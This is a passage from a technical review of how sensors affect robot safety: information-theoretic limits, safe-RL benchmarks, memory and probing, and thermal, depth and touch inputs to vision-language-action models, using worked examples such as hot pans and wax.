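In another example, which concerns safety directly, a simulated robot has to pass between six cylindrical obstacles by choosing one of ten prepared paths. The reward is 1 if it avoids a collision, so the expected reward is the probability of a safe passage. With a depth sensor that measures distance along only 5 rays, the upper limit on expected reward for any controller was 0.79, at 95 percent confidence because the calculation used random samples. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieved about 0.86, which proves, within that confidence, that the 50-ray sensor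 is better for the task. The comparison does not require finding the best controller for either sensor.

The robot in this example has to choose a path. If it could refuse to move, it would never collide, so the ceiling on safety alone would be 1 for every sensor. For a pan or a bottle, the reward should therefore count only the runs in which the robot both finishes the task and avoids harm.

To do the calculation, the designer must be able to compute the probability density of each observation in each state, and to draw samples of initial states and of how they change. The rewards must be bounded, and the set of actions must be finite. This is realistic for a depth sensor with five rays and a standard noise model, but for a camera in a kitchen, the designer would have to know how probable every image is when the wax is at 71 °C. The number of action sequences is another obstacle, because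 the method goes through all of them. With just three actions (up, down and stay), there are about 43 million possible 16-step plans.

### A tighter limit

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. Its limit is a lower bound on the cost of any controller, and it allows unbounded costs and continuous actions. The paper also corrects a weakness in how the earlier method counts information.

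Majumdar and colleagues calculate the information for a robot that follows a fixed plan and ignores its sensor. Such a robot strays far from its target, so its position is very uncertain and a sensor reading provides a lot of information about it. A well-controlled robot stays close to its target, so each reading provides less. Suppose a position sensor has a typical error of 10 centimeters. If the robot's position varies by about a meter, a reading provides up to 3.3 bits. If a good controller keeps the robot within about 10 centimeters of its target, the figure drops to 0.5 bits. Majumdar and colleagues' method uses the 3.3-bit figure even for the well-controlled robot, so its limit is too loose.

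The new limit has the form

$$J^*\ \ge\ \max_{\beta>0}\Big\{\min_u F_\beta(u)-\frac{I}{\beta}\Big\},\qquad F_\beta(u)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta J(u)}\big]$$

(simplified by combining all costs into one term). $J^*$ is the lowest expected cost any controller can achieve, and $J(u)$ is the cost of a run with the fixed action sequence $u$, which varies because of random disturbances. $I$ is the total information from the sensor, with natural logarithms in place of $\log_2$. $F_\beta$ is called the *free energy*, a term from physics. It is close to the average cost of the runs when $\beta$ is small and approaches the cost of the lowest-cost runs as $\beta$ grows. A sensor lets the controller adapt its actions to the disturbances, so more runs have low costs, and the term $I/\beta$ limits how much this can reduce the expected cost.

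The amount of information still depends on the controller. Pacelli and Theodorou avoid having to specify one by assuming that some controller has expected cost $J$ and checking whether that is possible. If $J$ is low, the robot must stay close to its target, which limits how much information the sensor can provide. Putting that limit into the formula gives a minimum cost. If the minimum is higher than $J$, no controller can achieve $J$. The lowest $J$ that passes this check is the lower bound on expected cost, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

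They tested how tight the limit is on a simple linear system whose optimal cost is known. The limit exceeds half of the optimal cost at a sensor noise of about 2, and 80 percent at about 10. They call this noise moderate, but it is large for this system, where the state typically strays only about 0.32 from its target without any control. A sensor with an error of 2 is already close to useless here, so the limit is tightest when the sensor hardly matters.

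Their other test is a simulated car that has to follow a figure eight while a sensor reports its position but not its heading. At a low noise level of 0.1, the lower limit on cost was about 10 percent of a standard controller's cost. With information counted the older way, the same formula gave a negative limit, which is uninformative because costs cannot be negative. The gap between the limit and the controller's cost is partly because the limit is too low. It may also be partly because the controller does worse than it could, but the best possible cost for the car is unknown.

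This method needs a model of the dynamics and a sensor whose readings are a known function of the state plus Gaussian noise. The self-referential step also needs a cost that keeps growing with the square of the distance from the target. A failure cost of 1 if the wax overheats and 0 otherwise doesn't qualify. Certifying the numerical result requires random disturbances that act through the controls, like a jerk of the steering wheel, and a bound on how strongly the cost curves. Pacelli and Theodorou estimated that bound from random samples, so their certificate for the car is approximate. They leave a rigorous version to future work.

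Nobody appears to have calculated either limit for a robot with an RGB camera and a hot pan. For now, the limits are more useful for comparing simple sensors, or deciding whether a range finder needs more rays, than for testing a camera.

### Do benchmarks contain hidden dangers?

Researchers usually compare safe learning methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. If those tasks included dangers that the camera cannot show, the scores would be evidence of how well the methods handle such dangers. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees a small color image from its own point of view and has to collect items or hit targets while keeping a cost within a budget. It may have to avoid lava, long falls, harmful items or injuring bystanders.

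Tomilin and colleagues formally describe the HASARD tasks as CPOMDPs. The agent sees only 90 degrees, so lava may be behind it, and on harder levels obstacles block its view. But lava is recognizable on sight, and nearly all the dangers in HASARD are visible to an agent that looks in the right direction. The tasks are also designed so that it is always possible to avoid the costs, though some require foresight. In one, the agent fires rockets at distant targets while bystanders wander about, and it has to anticipate where everyone will be when the rocket lands. The image shows the bystanders moving, which gives the agent evidence for that prediction.

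The task that comes closest to having a hidden danger is Remedy Rush, in which the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. On the two harder levels, the lights go out periodically and both kinds of items become invisible. The agent can wait, rely on its memory of where items were, or look for night-vision goggles, which stay visible in the dark. New items appear about every 3.5 seconds, so a harmful item that appears during a blackout is hidden until the lights come back on.

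The scores for Remedy Rush do not show how much the darkness alone lowers the reward. PPOPID, the most reliable of the tested methods, continually adjusts the penalty for harm. It earned a reward of 38 on the first level, 33 on the second and 14 on the third, with a cost of about 5 each time. But the third level also has twice as many harmful items as the first and a third as many health vials at the start, and these differences could account for some of the decline.

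Training explains at least part of the low score on the third level. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent on that level for 300 million steps and another for 100 million steps on each level in turn. The agent that started on the easier levels scored 18.8 on the third level, and the other scored 6.7. Both had the same view of the game, so missing information cannot explain the difference.

The same caution applies to tests that add a sensor. When the team added a depth channel to a task about climbing down into a cave, the reward rose by 34 percent. The depth channel may have provided distances that the agent could not have worked out from the color image, or it may only have made distances easier to learn. In another task, the reward rose by 21 percent when the image was replaced with a simplified version that gives each type of object its own fixed color. This also suggests that the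 agents did not use everything the original image showed.

Other benchmarks don't fill the gap. Tomilin and colleagues compare HASARD with seven earlier benchmarks, only three of which offer camera input: the driving simulators CARLA and MetaDrive, and Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks, the agent moves toward a target while avoiding obstacles that stand still or follow fixed paths. In CARLA, a van can hide a pedestrian from the car, but the pedestrian is visible after stepping out.

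A good score on HASARD shows that a method can learn from images to balance reward against harm, and that it can remember, look around and time its actions. A method that fails on visible lava is unlikely to manage an invisible hot plate. Tomilin and colleagues say that an agent that excels at their tasks would still be far from ready for driving or assisting people. A good score doesn't show that a method would notice what its camera misses, because the tasks hardly ever require it.

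It would be easy to build a task that tests what a sensor reveals. In Remedy Rush, a designer could make one kind of harmful item look identical to a health item and add an optional sensor channel that tells them apart. The simulator tracks which items are harmful, so it could label them correctly without extra work, and the designer could use thousands of runs instead of the four recordings of wax. The designer could then set the share of harmful items, calculate the best possible performance without the channel, and measure how far each learning method falls short of it.

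## Can memory or test actions replace a missing sensor?

A robot with only an RGB camera can learn about a pan's heat by remembering what it saw earlier, such as someone switching on a burner, or by doing something to the pan that makes the heat visible.

### A clock in place of a thermometer

Suppose a robot watches someone set a pan of wax on a hot plate. It knows that the wax starts at 22 °C and that this hot plate heats it by about 0.25 °C per second. After $t$ seconds, its estimate of the temperature is

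$$T(t)=22+0.25\,t$$

which reaches the limit of 72 °C after 200 seconds. If the true heating rate may be up to 10 percent higher or lower, the robot has to lift the pan after 182 seconds to be sure. By then the wax is somewhere between 63 and 72 °C. The earlier rule for the thermal camera, which took the pan off at a reading of 67 °C, was no more precise.

But the clock's error grows the longer the pan stays on the heat, and the estimate depends on knowing the wax's starting temperature. If the wax was already at 50 °C when it arrived, it would pass the limit after 88 seconds.

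Kim and colleagues started each recording of the simulated vehicle with a random heat between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.8 is a failure. A recording lasted at most 100 steps, and at the rate printed in the paper, 100 steps on the hot plate add only 0.15. Even a model with a memory of every image would therefore have little information about the heat of a vehicle that had stayed on the plate throughout.

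Memory may not help with the opaque bottle. If someone hands the robot a closed bottle that is equally likely to be full or empty, its earlier images contain no information about what is inside, so its estimated probability that the bottle is full stays at one half however many images it stores. But if the robot saw someone fill the bottle, remembering one image of that is enough to know the bottle is full, as long as nobody has poured anything out since.

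A pan also differs from a bottle in that it cools with time, while a bottle does not empty itself. If a pan comes off the burner at no more than 250 °C in a 22 °C room, and its excess over room temperature halves every seven minutes, it will be below 40 °C after 26 minutes, whatever its starting temperature. So a robot that doesn't know how hot such a pan is can put it on a steel rack and wait.

### How learners remember

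A learner that receives images has to work out what to remember. One common solution is a *recurrent* latent state, like the one in the world models for the wax, which can carry old evidence from step to step. Hogewind and colleagues used this idea in 2022 for Safe SLAC, an early method for learning from images under a cost limit.

They trained its model to predict the next image, the next reward and whether the next step would incur a cost. Predicting the cost gives the latent state a reason to keep information about danger. Two further networks then estimate, from the latent state, how much reward and how much cost will follow an action. The policy maximizes the first estimate minus $\lambda$ times the second, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when training runs exceed the cost budget and lowers it when they stay below. It uses the costs that actually occurred for this adjustment, because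 the estimated costs turned out to be too biased to produce safe policies. (The training also begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, which is acceptable in a simulator and probably nowhere else.)

The team tested Safe SLAC on six simulated Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot with a forward-facing camera has to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. Safe SLAC found policies within the budget in nearly all of them. For a four-legged robot, it slightly exceeded the budget until the team let $\lambda$ adapt faster. The team also compared two kinds of memory on one task. A policy given the latent state earned more reward than one given a short list of recent images and actions, and both were safe by the end of training.

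In the box-pushing task, however, the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot must rely on earlier images. Safe SLAC stayed safe but barely improved its reward. Simpler methods that received sensor readings instead of images earned much more. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the failure to the blocked view, which seems plausible. The earlier images may have contained all the necessary evidence, but the learner did not use it well.

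Instead of a recurrent state, Zaccaria and colleagues use a fixed window of the last $l+1$ observations and the $l$ actions between them, and treat every possible window as a state that the agent can see. They assign each window the average reward and cost under the belief based on that window alone. The result is an ordinary constrained decision process, and their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty for cost.

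A window loses whatever happened before it began, so the guarantee needs an assumption that old evidence becomes unimportant. They call it *uniform filter stability*. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that lead to different beliefs, and add the same action $a$ and observation $o$ to both. The distance between the beliefs must then shrink by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

$$\big\|b^{h,a,o}-b^{h',a,o}\big\|\le(1-\kappa)\,\big\|b^{h}-b^{h'}\big\|$$

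(Distance here means total variation distance, as in the comparison of hot and cold pans.) A cooling pan can satisfy this condition. For example, $\kappa=0.1$ if a hot pan has a 10 percent chance of having cooled by the next step and the images contain nothing about heat. The bottle violates the condition because if one robot has seen someone fill it and another has not, their beliefs are as far apart after a thousand identical images as at the start. A window of any fixed length will eventually drop the frame that showed the bottle being filled.

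Their second assumption is that some policy keeps the expected cost below the limit with room to spare. Under both assumptions, replacing the full history with a window changes the expected total reward or cost of a policy by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The theorem uses this to bound how far the learned policies fall short of the best possible reward and how far they exceed the cost limit. The bounds also include the error in estimating each policy's reward and cost, and a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training rounds. Zaccaria and colleagues describe these as the first such guarantees to cover both reward and constraint after a finite amount of learning. But the bounds apply to averages over all the policies produced during training, so they don't guarantee anything about the single policy that a designer would finally install.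 A policy that exceeds the cost limit in one round can be offset by one that stays well below it in another.

A small $\delta$ also requires a long window. For the cooling pan with $\gamma=0.9$, a window of 4 gives $\delta=131$, although no policy's total can exceed 10. Getting $\delta$ below 1 takes a window of 51. With five observations and four actions, there are about $10^{67}$ windows of that length, and the algorithm keeps a table entry for each.

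In practice short windows can do much better than the bound suggests. Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, where an agent has to cross to a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The agent sees only a label, such as "edge" or "near hazard", which is wrong some of the time and which many cells share. "Near hazard" does not reveal on which side the hazard lies, but the agent's recent moves may. The limit on the expected discounted cost was 0.692:

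| Policy | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1.60 | 0.682 |
| Window of 2 | 2.75 | 0.331 |
| Window of 4 | 3.33 | 0.237 |
| Planner with the full history and an exact model | 3.43 | 0 |
| Agent that sees its position | 4.16 | 0 |

The first three rows are averages over 10,000 training rounds, including the early ones. Memory roughly doubled the reward and removed about two thirds of the violation, but with a window of 4 the average cost was still a third above the limit. The last two rows show that even a planner with perfect memory and the exact probabilities gets about 18 percent less reward than an agent that can see where it is.

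### Five steps of history

Kim and colleagues ran a small test of memory with the simulated vehicle. They gave each world model five steps of a drive and had its failure classifier judge whether the vehicle was too hot at that moment. The F1 score was 0.914 for the RGB-only model and 0.981 for the model with thermal input. Nearly nine in ten of the RGB-only model's errors were false alarms. With "unsafe" as the category to be detected, the F1 scores are about 0.82 and 0.95.

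Five steps on the plate add less than 1 percent of the heat the vehicle can take, so the test provides very little evidence about whether a model could track heat over a long stay.

Training did not require the models to have a long memory either. The world model for the wax learned from sequences of 64 frames, or about 21 seconds, and the filter's simulated futures started from segments of five frames. It is an open question whether an RGB-only model would learn to use elapsed time if it saw whole heating cycles from a known start, but answering it would take little effort.

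### Making the camera informative

A cook who does not know whether a pan is hot may flick a drop of water onto it. Suppose a robot does the same. The camera sees steam on 70 percent of hot pans and, because of glare or a passing reflection, seems to see it on 2 percent of cold ones. As before, one pan in five is hot. If the drop lies there quietly, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{hot}\mid\text{no steam})=\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.98}\approx 0.07$$

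A second drop without steam lowers the probability that the pan is hot to about 2 percent, provided that the two tests are independent. If steam does appear, the probability is 90 percent.

After a drop of water lands on a pan, the probability of the next image depends on the pan's temperature, even though the camera is the same. This also limits the sensor tests in the previous section, because an information score computed from recordings in which nobody touches the pans does not measure what the camera could detect after a drop of water.

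With the limits used earlier for the pans, the best expected rewards are as follows, if testing costs nothing:

| Drops | Probability of "hot" if all are quiet | Reward, average limit of 0.05 | Reward, belief limit of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Two drops make the RGB camera about as useful as the imperfect thermal sensor, which earned 0.82 and 0.78. A third drop adds almost nothing under the average limit. Under the belief limit it lowers the reward, because each extra drop adds another chance of a false alarm when the pan is cold. A robot that stops after two quiet drops avoids this loss.

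The weak point is the assumption that the drops give independent evidence. Water boils at about 100 °C, so a pan at 90 °C can burn someone without making any drop sizzle. If every hot pan that the test misses is below the boiling point, the probability of "hot" stays near 7 percent however many more drops are added. The test would be useless for the wax, because its limit of 72 °C is also below the boiling point.

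Other dangers need different tests. For example, a robot could weigh the opaque bottle on a kitchen scale by reading the display with its camera. A robot arm can also measure height by touch, without a depth sensor. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent preparing to put a peg in a hole touched the table at three points with its closed fingers. From these touches it worked out that the table rose by 3.4 millimeters every 10 centimeters. It also found that the top of a transparent board was 24.7 millimeters above the table, close to the 25 millimeters in the board's design. No one had programmed this behavior.

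### What a test costs

A test is often most dangerous when the hazard it checks for is present, and a cost limit has to count that harm too. For example, dropping water into a pan of hot oil can spatter the oil across the kitchen. Suppose a drop causes a harmful spatter on one hot pan in ten. Testing every pan once then has an expected cost of 0.02, which uses 40 percent of the cost limit before the robot grasps anything, and the best reward falls from 0.70 to 0.42. Adding a second drop, only on pans where the first was quiet, increases the expected cost by 0.006 and raises the best reward to 0.79.

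*Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of systems that move to see better, warns that a robot arm may hit or damage an object while revealing its hidden state. The information gained does not alone justify the action, especially when another look would add little.

Walking robots are the best physical examples of testing under a safety constraint, because ground that looks solid may collapse. *Traversability analysis with vision and terrain probing for safe legged robot navigation* (2022) describes a laboratory run in which a legged robot pressed on suspicious ground with a separate probing arm. The robot measured the force, estimated that the soft patch would probably collapse, and planned a new route before walking there. It stands still during the test and does not have to put its weight on the ground being tested.

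Before taking a step, the four-legged robot in *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (2025) presses on the ground with its foot, applying the range of forces that walking could produce. If the ground holds, the robot tests four more points, each 2.5 centimeters from the first, because the edge of the foot also needs support. If the ground gives way, the robot tries up to three other footholds, and if they all fail it can return to a safe position. Cameras only speed up the choice of foothold, and the robot relies on probing for safety. Probing makes it walk much more slowly. Ideally, it would probe only where the ground might collapse, but it would need other evidence to identify those places.

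### Why a learner may never try

Engineers wrote the probing routines for both walking robots. A robot that learns from reward has to discover such a routine, and the reward may point the other way. Suppose every grasp earns 1 and grasping a hot pan brings a penalty of 10. Leaving all pans alone then earns 0, and grasping all of them earns −1 on average. After a drop of water, there are four simple ways to respond:

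- never grasp: 0
- always grasp: −1
- grasp only if there is steam: −1.24
- grasp only if there is no steam: +0.24

Only the last one makes the drop worthwhile. A learner that drops water and then responds at random averages −0.5, so early in training, the drop looks worse than doing nothing. Any time the test takes makes it look even worse.

Planners that know all the probabilities have a similar difficulty. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. Gathering information delays the reward, and its benefit appears only in simulations that continue with the right sequence of actions. With unlimited time POMCP would find that sequence, but with limited time it often neglects the informative actions.

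The agent that touched the table discovered a test, but it had a reason to look for one, since a peg that misses the hole is an immediate, visible failure. A robot that grasps untested pans succeeds four times out of five, and if its camera cannot show the damage from the fifth grasp, nothing prompts it to look for a test.

A designer can use a safety constraint to give a robot a reason to gather information when the reward does not. In the kitchen planning problem of Wang and colleagues, a robot has to cross an area with obstacles in unknown places and pick up a cup. Four of its ten actions only let it look at a neighboring cell, with known rates of false positives and false negatives. The robot must keep its estimated probability of a collision below a limit, so it has to look first or go around when the way ahead is too uncertain, even though looking earns no reward. In the largest test,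 the planner checked about 120 candidate plans out of an estimated $10^{21}$. The tests used a computer model of a PR2 robot, with no physical trials, and planning time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

Another approach is to reward information directly. A reward for information in general would encourage the robot to study irrelevant details, such as the color of the tiles. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) therefore chooses observations that reduce uncertainty about whether the system will be safe $k$ steps from now. A similar measure would have revealed the value of the touch sensor for the rice. The method is meant for monitors that lack the resources to observe everything, and it can only choose among available observations.

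A robot with such a reward also needs to know when to stop looking. *Active Visual Perception* points out that a system may keep collecting views while its confidence remains unstable, and that it has to recognize when another observation cannot resolve its uncertainty. If a hot pan and a cold one look identical from every angle, more views won't help. After the second look, the robot should drop some water on the pan, put it on the rack to cool, or leave it alone.

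## What changes when the robot carries an extra sensor?

A robot with a thermal camera can detect that a pan is hot without dripping water on it or remembering who switched on the burner. In the wax experiment, adding thermal input raised the number of pans the robot lifted from 3 out of 20 to all 20. Kim and colleagues trained the world model in that experiment on both thermal and ordinary camera images from the start.

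Most other recent work on thermal cameras for robot arms starts from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Developers train it on a huge number of color images and hardly any thermal ones. A designer then adapts it by training it to imitate *demonstrations*, recordings of the task being done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. In the VLA studies below, the network receives no reward and has no cost limit.

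### Feeding heat to a network trained on color

The simplest method is to turn temperatures into colors and give the model the resulting image as if it were another photograph. Yu and colleagues did this in Safe-Night VLA. They froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the part that produces movements. The method relies on the encoder recognizing shapes in false colors, not just in photographs.

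In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) replaced the robot's external color camera with a thermal one and kept a color camera on the wrist. The thermal camera's color scale ran from 20 to 35 °C, which is enough to tell warm water from cold, but a mug at 40 °C and a hair straightener at 180 °C would presumably look equally bright.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVLA*, painted the sensor readings onto the color image instead:

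$$I'=M\odot I_{\text{sensor}}+(1-M)\odot I_{\text{RGB}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for pixels that belong to relevant objects and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. A language model identifies the relevant objects from the instruction, and another network finds their outlines. The resulting image is an ordinary photograph with a few recolored objects, which suits an encoder trained on photographs.

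The same method works for radar and microphones, once software has turned their signals into a map of where the echo or sound comes from. The robot had to pick out a cold drink, open whichever closed box had something in it, and uncover a ringing phone. Over 25 trials per task, it succeeded an average of 25 percent of the time with RGB images only, 56 percent with separate sensor images added, and 84 percent with the sensor readings painted onto the RGB image.

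A designer can also give the thermal image its own encoder and join the results later. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-VLA*, split each thermal image into one that shows what is colder than the background and one that shows what is hotter. An encoder turns each into a list of numbers, and the network adds these to the numbers $Z_{\text{RGB}}$ from the color image:

$$Z'_{\text{cold}}=Z_{\text{RGB}}+\alpha Z_{\text{cold}},\qquad Z'_{\text{hot}}=Z_{\text{RGB}}+\beta Z_{\text{hot}}$$

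The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1 and depend on the instruction and the thermal image. On four temperature tasks with a humanoid robot, this version succeeded in 86 percent of trials on average, compared with 68 percent when the same base model received the thermal image as just another picture. Measuring temperature relative to the background helps when the room temperature changes, but it discards the absolute temperature, which is necessary for enforcing a limit in degrees.

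### Hot bottles and a buried chicken wing

Yu and colleagues built Safe-Night VLA on GR00T-N1.5, an NVIDIA model with about three billion parameters. They recorded 600 demonstrations on a Franka arm: 200 of picking up a hot or cold bottle, 200 of digging a warm chicken wing out of cat litter, and 200 of touching a box.

Four models were trained separately, each with a different combination of sensors and a blank image in place of any camera it lacked. This is a fairer comparison than disconnecting cameras from a single trained model, because each model could adapt to its own sensors during training.

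In the bottle tests, they also placed an upright heated object on the table that had not been there in training, so reaching for the hottest thing in view would not always work. The success rates without the safety filter, from 50 trials each, were:

| Task and lighting | RGB | RGB and depth | RGB and thermal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, normal light | 32% | 24% | 78% | 72% |
| Bottle, dim light | 0% | 10% | 10% | 56% |
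| Buried wing, normal light | 14% | 24% | 60% | 74% |
| Buried wing, dim light | 0% | 0% | 42% | 68% |

A robot that cannot tell the bottles apart will choose the right one about half the time at best, and it will fumble some of the grasps. The 32 percent success rate for RGB is therefore consistent with guessing, but the 78 percent with thermal input is too high for guessing to explain. The 78 and 72 percent results differ by only three trials, which is too few to show that depth made the robot worse at this task.

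The dim-light results are more surprising. The team darkened the RGB images in software and left the other two cameras unchanged, so the thermal image still showed which bottle was hot. The success rate with RGB and thermal fell from 78 to 10 percent. The cold bottle barely stood out from the room in the thermal image, which could explain failures when it was the target. But if the hot bottle was the target in about half of the trials, the robot must have failed at most of those too.

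Adding depth data raised the rate to 56 percent, probably because it helps the arm reach the bottle when the color image is too dark. A sensor's contribution can depend heavily on which other sensors are working.

### A filter for shapes

The safety filter in Safe-Night VLA is a *control barrier function*. For each proposed movement, it finds the closest change in joint angles $\Delta q$ that satisfies

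$$\nabla h(q)^{\top}\Delta q+\gamma\,h(q)\ge 0$$

where $h(q)$ is the smallest distance between the robot and the modeled obstacles at joint angles $q$. The first term is the approximate change in that distance, so the robot may use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining distance in one step. With $\gamma=0.2$, for example, it may move 2 centimeters closer to an obstacle that is 10 centimeters away, but only 2 millimeters closer to one that is 1 centimeter away.

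In normal light, the filter raised the success rate on the bottles from 78 to 86 percent with RGB and thermal cameras, and from 72 to 82 percent with all three cameras. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier failures came from conflicts with the tabletop or the heated object, not from choosing the wrong bottle.

The filter's formula does not include temperature. The filter kept the arm away from the heated object because the team had modeled the object's shape, and it would have done the same for a cold object of that shape. When told to pick the hot bottle, the robot was supposed to grasp the bottle, which was at 60 °C.

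The experiment shows that a thermal camera can help a robot find a hot object, but it doesn't test whether the robot can learn to avoid one. The camera provides the same information for both tasks, but nothing in the training marked heat as harmful. Yu and colleagues leave temperature-aware obstacle avoidance to future work.

Son and colleagues come closer to testing safety. Their robot had to remove the one overheated battery from three on a conveyor belt. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the thermal camera and 3 of 10 with only color cameras, which is about the success rate of picking at random. In another task, the robot tidied the area around a power strip and had to turn off a hot hair straightener. It turned the straightener off in 9 of 10 trials with the thermal camera and 3 of 10 without it.

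In both cases, though, the robot was supposed to handle the hot object. A robot that has learned to switch off a hot straightener may still put a plastic bag on one.

### More cameras, worse choices

The mirror task gives the clearest sign that an extra sensor can make a trained policy worse. The demonstrations contained one or two real boxes and no mirrors, and the arm always moved 20 centimeters forward for a far box and 20 centimeters down for a near one. In the test, Yu and colleagues placed a single box in front of a mirror and told the robot to touch the box. They judged only the first movement the model proposed, which showed whether it was aiming for the real box or its reflection.

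In normal light and without the filter, the model with RGB and thermal input chose correctly in 12 of 20 trials. The model that also had depth did so in only 4 of 20, about as few as the models with RGB alone (2) or RGB and depth (3).

If the two models with thermal input were equally good, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But each number comes from one trained model, and in dim light the gap was just 7 to 5, so depth may generally do less harm than it appears to here.

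(The results with the filter are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues say that they counted any movement blocked by the filter as a failure, which should make it impossible for the filter to raise the score. But the scores rose from 12 to 19 and from 4 to 15. Perhaps they scored some movements after the filter had corrected them.)

The drop likely occurs because a depth camera usually measures a reflection as if it were a real object behind the mirror. With depth added, two of the three images would then show two boxes, and only the thermal image would show one.

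This is consistent with the theorem that extra information cannot hurt an optimal agent, which could ignore the depth image. But the model learned only from demonstrations in which the three cameras always agreed on the number of boxes. Policies that rely on the thermal camera, the depth camera, or the majority fit those demonstrations equally well and behave differently only in front of a mirror. The model might learn which camera to rely on from a few demonstrations with a mirror, but not from thousands more without one.

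Added sensors can also make a robot worse at tasks that do not need them. When Chen and colleagues gave the thermal image to an existing VLA called π0.5 as an extra image, its success rate fell from 93 to 85 percent at choosing a bottle by position and from 84 to 71 percent at choosing between milk and cola. Their own method, which adds thermal information to the color features, made these drops smaller but did not eliminate them.

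In *HEARTH*, a simulated comparison by Su, Li and colleagues (2026), the same base model told a phone from a sponge in 20 of 20 trials without thermal input and 19 of 20 with it. A difference of one trial is no evidence that thermal input harmed performance.

*MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) helps explain such losses by measuring separately how often a robot chooses the right object and how often it handles the chosen object correctly. The study tested the VLA π0 on tasks that required a thermal camera, a microphone or radar. Adding the raw sensor images raised the share of trials in which π0 chose the right object from 49 to 86 percent. But the share in which it handled the chosen object correctly fell from 43 to 28 percent, so overall success rose only from 21 to 28 percent.

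### A sensor that makes no difference

A robot can also carry a thermal camera but barely use it. In the demonstrations that Chen and colleagues recorded, a drink's appearance often indicated its temperature. In a later test, they swapped the temperatures so that the milk was cold and the cola was warm, and the success rate of π0.5 with thermal input dropped from 85 to 10 percent.

Random choices would have been right about 50 percent of the time, so the model must have been choosing mainly by appearance. The thermal image showed the right answer, but the model had learned that milk is hot. Chen and colleagues' own model reached 60 percent, which is better but would still be too low to be safe if a wrong choice meant a burn.

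The 85 percent result in the ordinary test did not reveal this. A robot could learn to judge temperature by location if its demonstrations always show hot pans on the stove and cold ones on the shelf. A designer can easily test for this by putting a hot pan on the shelf.

Some methods also discard sensor evidence of danger by design. In Guo and colleagues' method, the thermal reading appears only on objects the language model considers relevant to the instruction. If the instruction is to fetch the cold drink, a hot burner next to it may keep its normal color. Liu and colleagues go further and have the model choose one sensor for each task, or none if it considers RGB sufficient. For "bring me the mug", it could easily choose none, even when the mug is dangerously hot.

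Both methods help a robot find what a person has asked for. Safety constraints usually concern things the person didn't mention, so the thermal image has to reach a safety filter regardless of the instruction.

### Touch and broken objects

The most direct comparison of sensors on a safety outcome is *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of touch. In it, a simulated arm picks up soft objects, such as bakery goods, and places them in a container. The arm can drop an object by gripping too loosely or squash it by gripping too tightly. A run counted as safe only if the robot finished the task without dropping the object or deforming it beyond that object's limit. The simulator measured the deformation but did not give the robot that measurement.

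With cameras alone, 21.4 percent of runs were safe. Adding touch sensors to both fingers raised this to 35.6 percent, while the share of runs that reached the goal stayed about the same. Counting only completed tasks would not have shown the benefit. But even with touch, nearly two thirds of the runs ended in failure or damage.

Touch can help because objects that look alike may need different grips. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of tactile sensors, reports that policies with only vision tended to use an average gripper opening for light and heavy objects that the camera could not distinguish, while policies with touch learned a different opening for each.

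Experiments on real robots provide similar evidence. In *TACT* (2025), a humanoid had to lift a thin paper box with both arms, and crushing the box counted as a failure. When the box was a size not in the training data, only the policy with both vision and touch succeeded. In *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025), robots that learned to light matches used too much or too little force less often when they had touch as well as vision.

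Touch does not always help. In *HapTile* (2026), adding touch raised one policy's success at inserting a peg from 0 to 90 percent. With a different policy, adding touch lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 80 to 30 percent and at pouring from 50 to 20 percent, possibly because the policy relied too heavily on the touch signals. Yet touch had helped Kim and colleagues' world model foresee spilled rice, so even for pouring, the benefit depends on how the robot learns to use the sensor.

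The sensor's position also matters. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested two methods that combine vision and touch, and neither meaningfully improved success or reduced forces. When threading a nut onto a screw, the robot hit the object hard with the back of its finger. The touch sensor covered only the inside of the fingertip, so it did not record the impact.

### When the extra sensor fails

A robot that depends on a thermal camera can fail in a new way, because the camera can stop working. Chen and colleagues set the thermal contribution in their trained network to zero, which has roughly the same effect. Success on the basic bottle task fell from 100 to 50 percent. The robot still reached, grasped and placed objects, but it no longer reliably chose them by temperature.

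The robot would appear to be working normally while getting every other bottle wrong. Checking the camera separately and stopping the robot when the signal is missing is therefore safer than expecting the policy to pause. A camera that keeps repeating its last image is harder to detect than a missing signal, because the image looks plausible and may show a pan from before it got hot.

Yu and colleagues' dim-light test comes closer to testing this kind of failure than their comparison with blank images, which does not test it because each model had trained with the same cameras blank. Losing most of the color image in dim light cut success on the bottles by 68 percentage points for the model with RGB and thermal input, but by only 16 points for the model that also had a depth camera. This result supports including the depth camera, which the mirror test alone would not.

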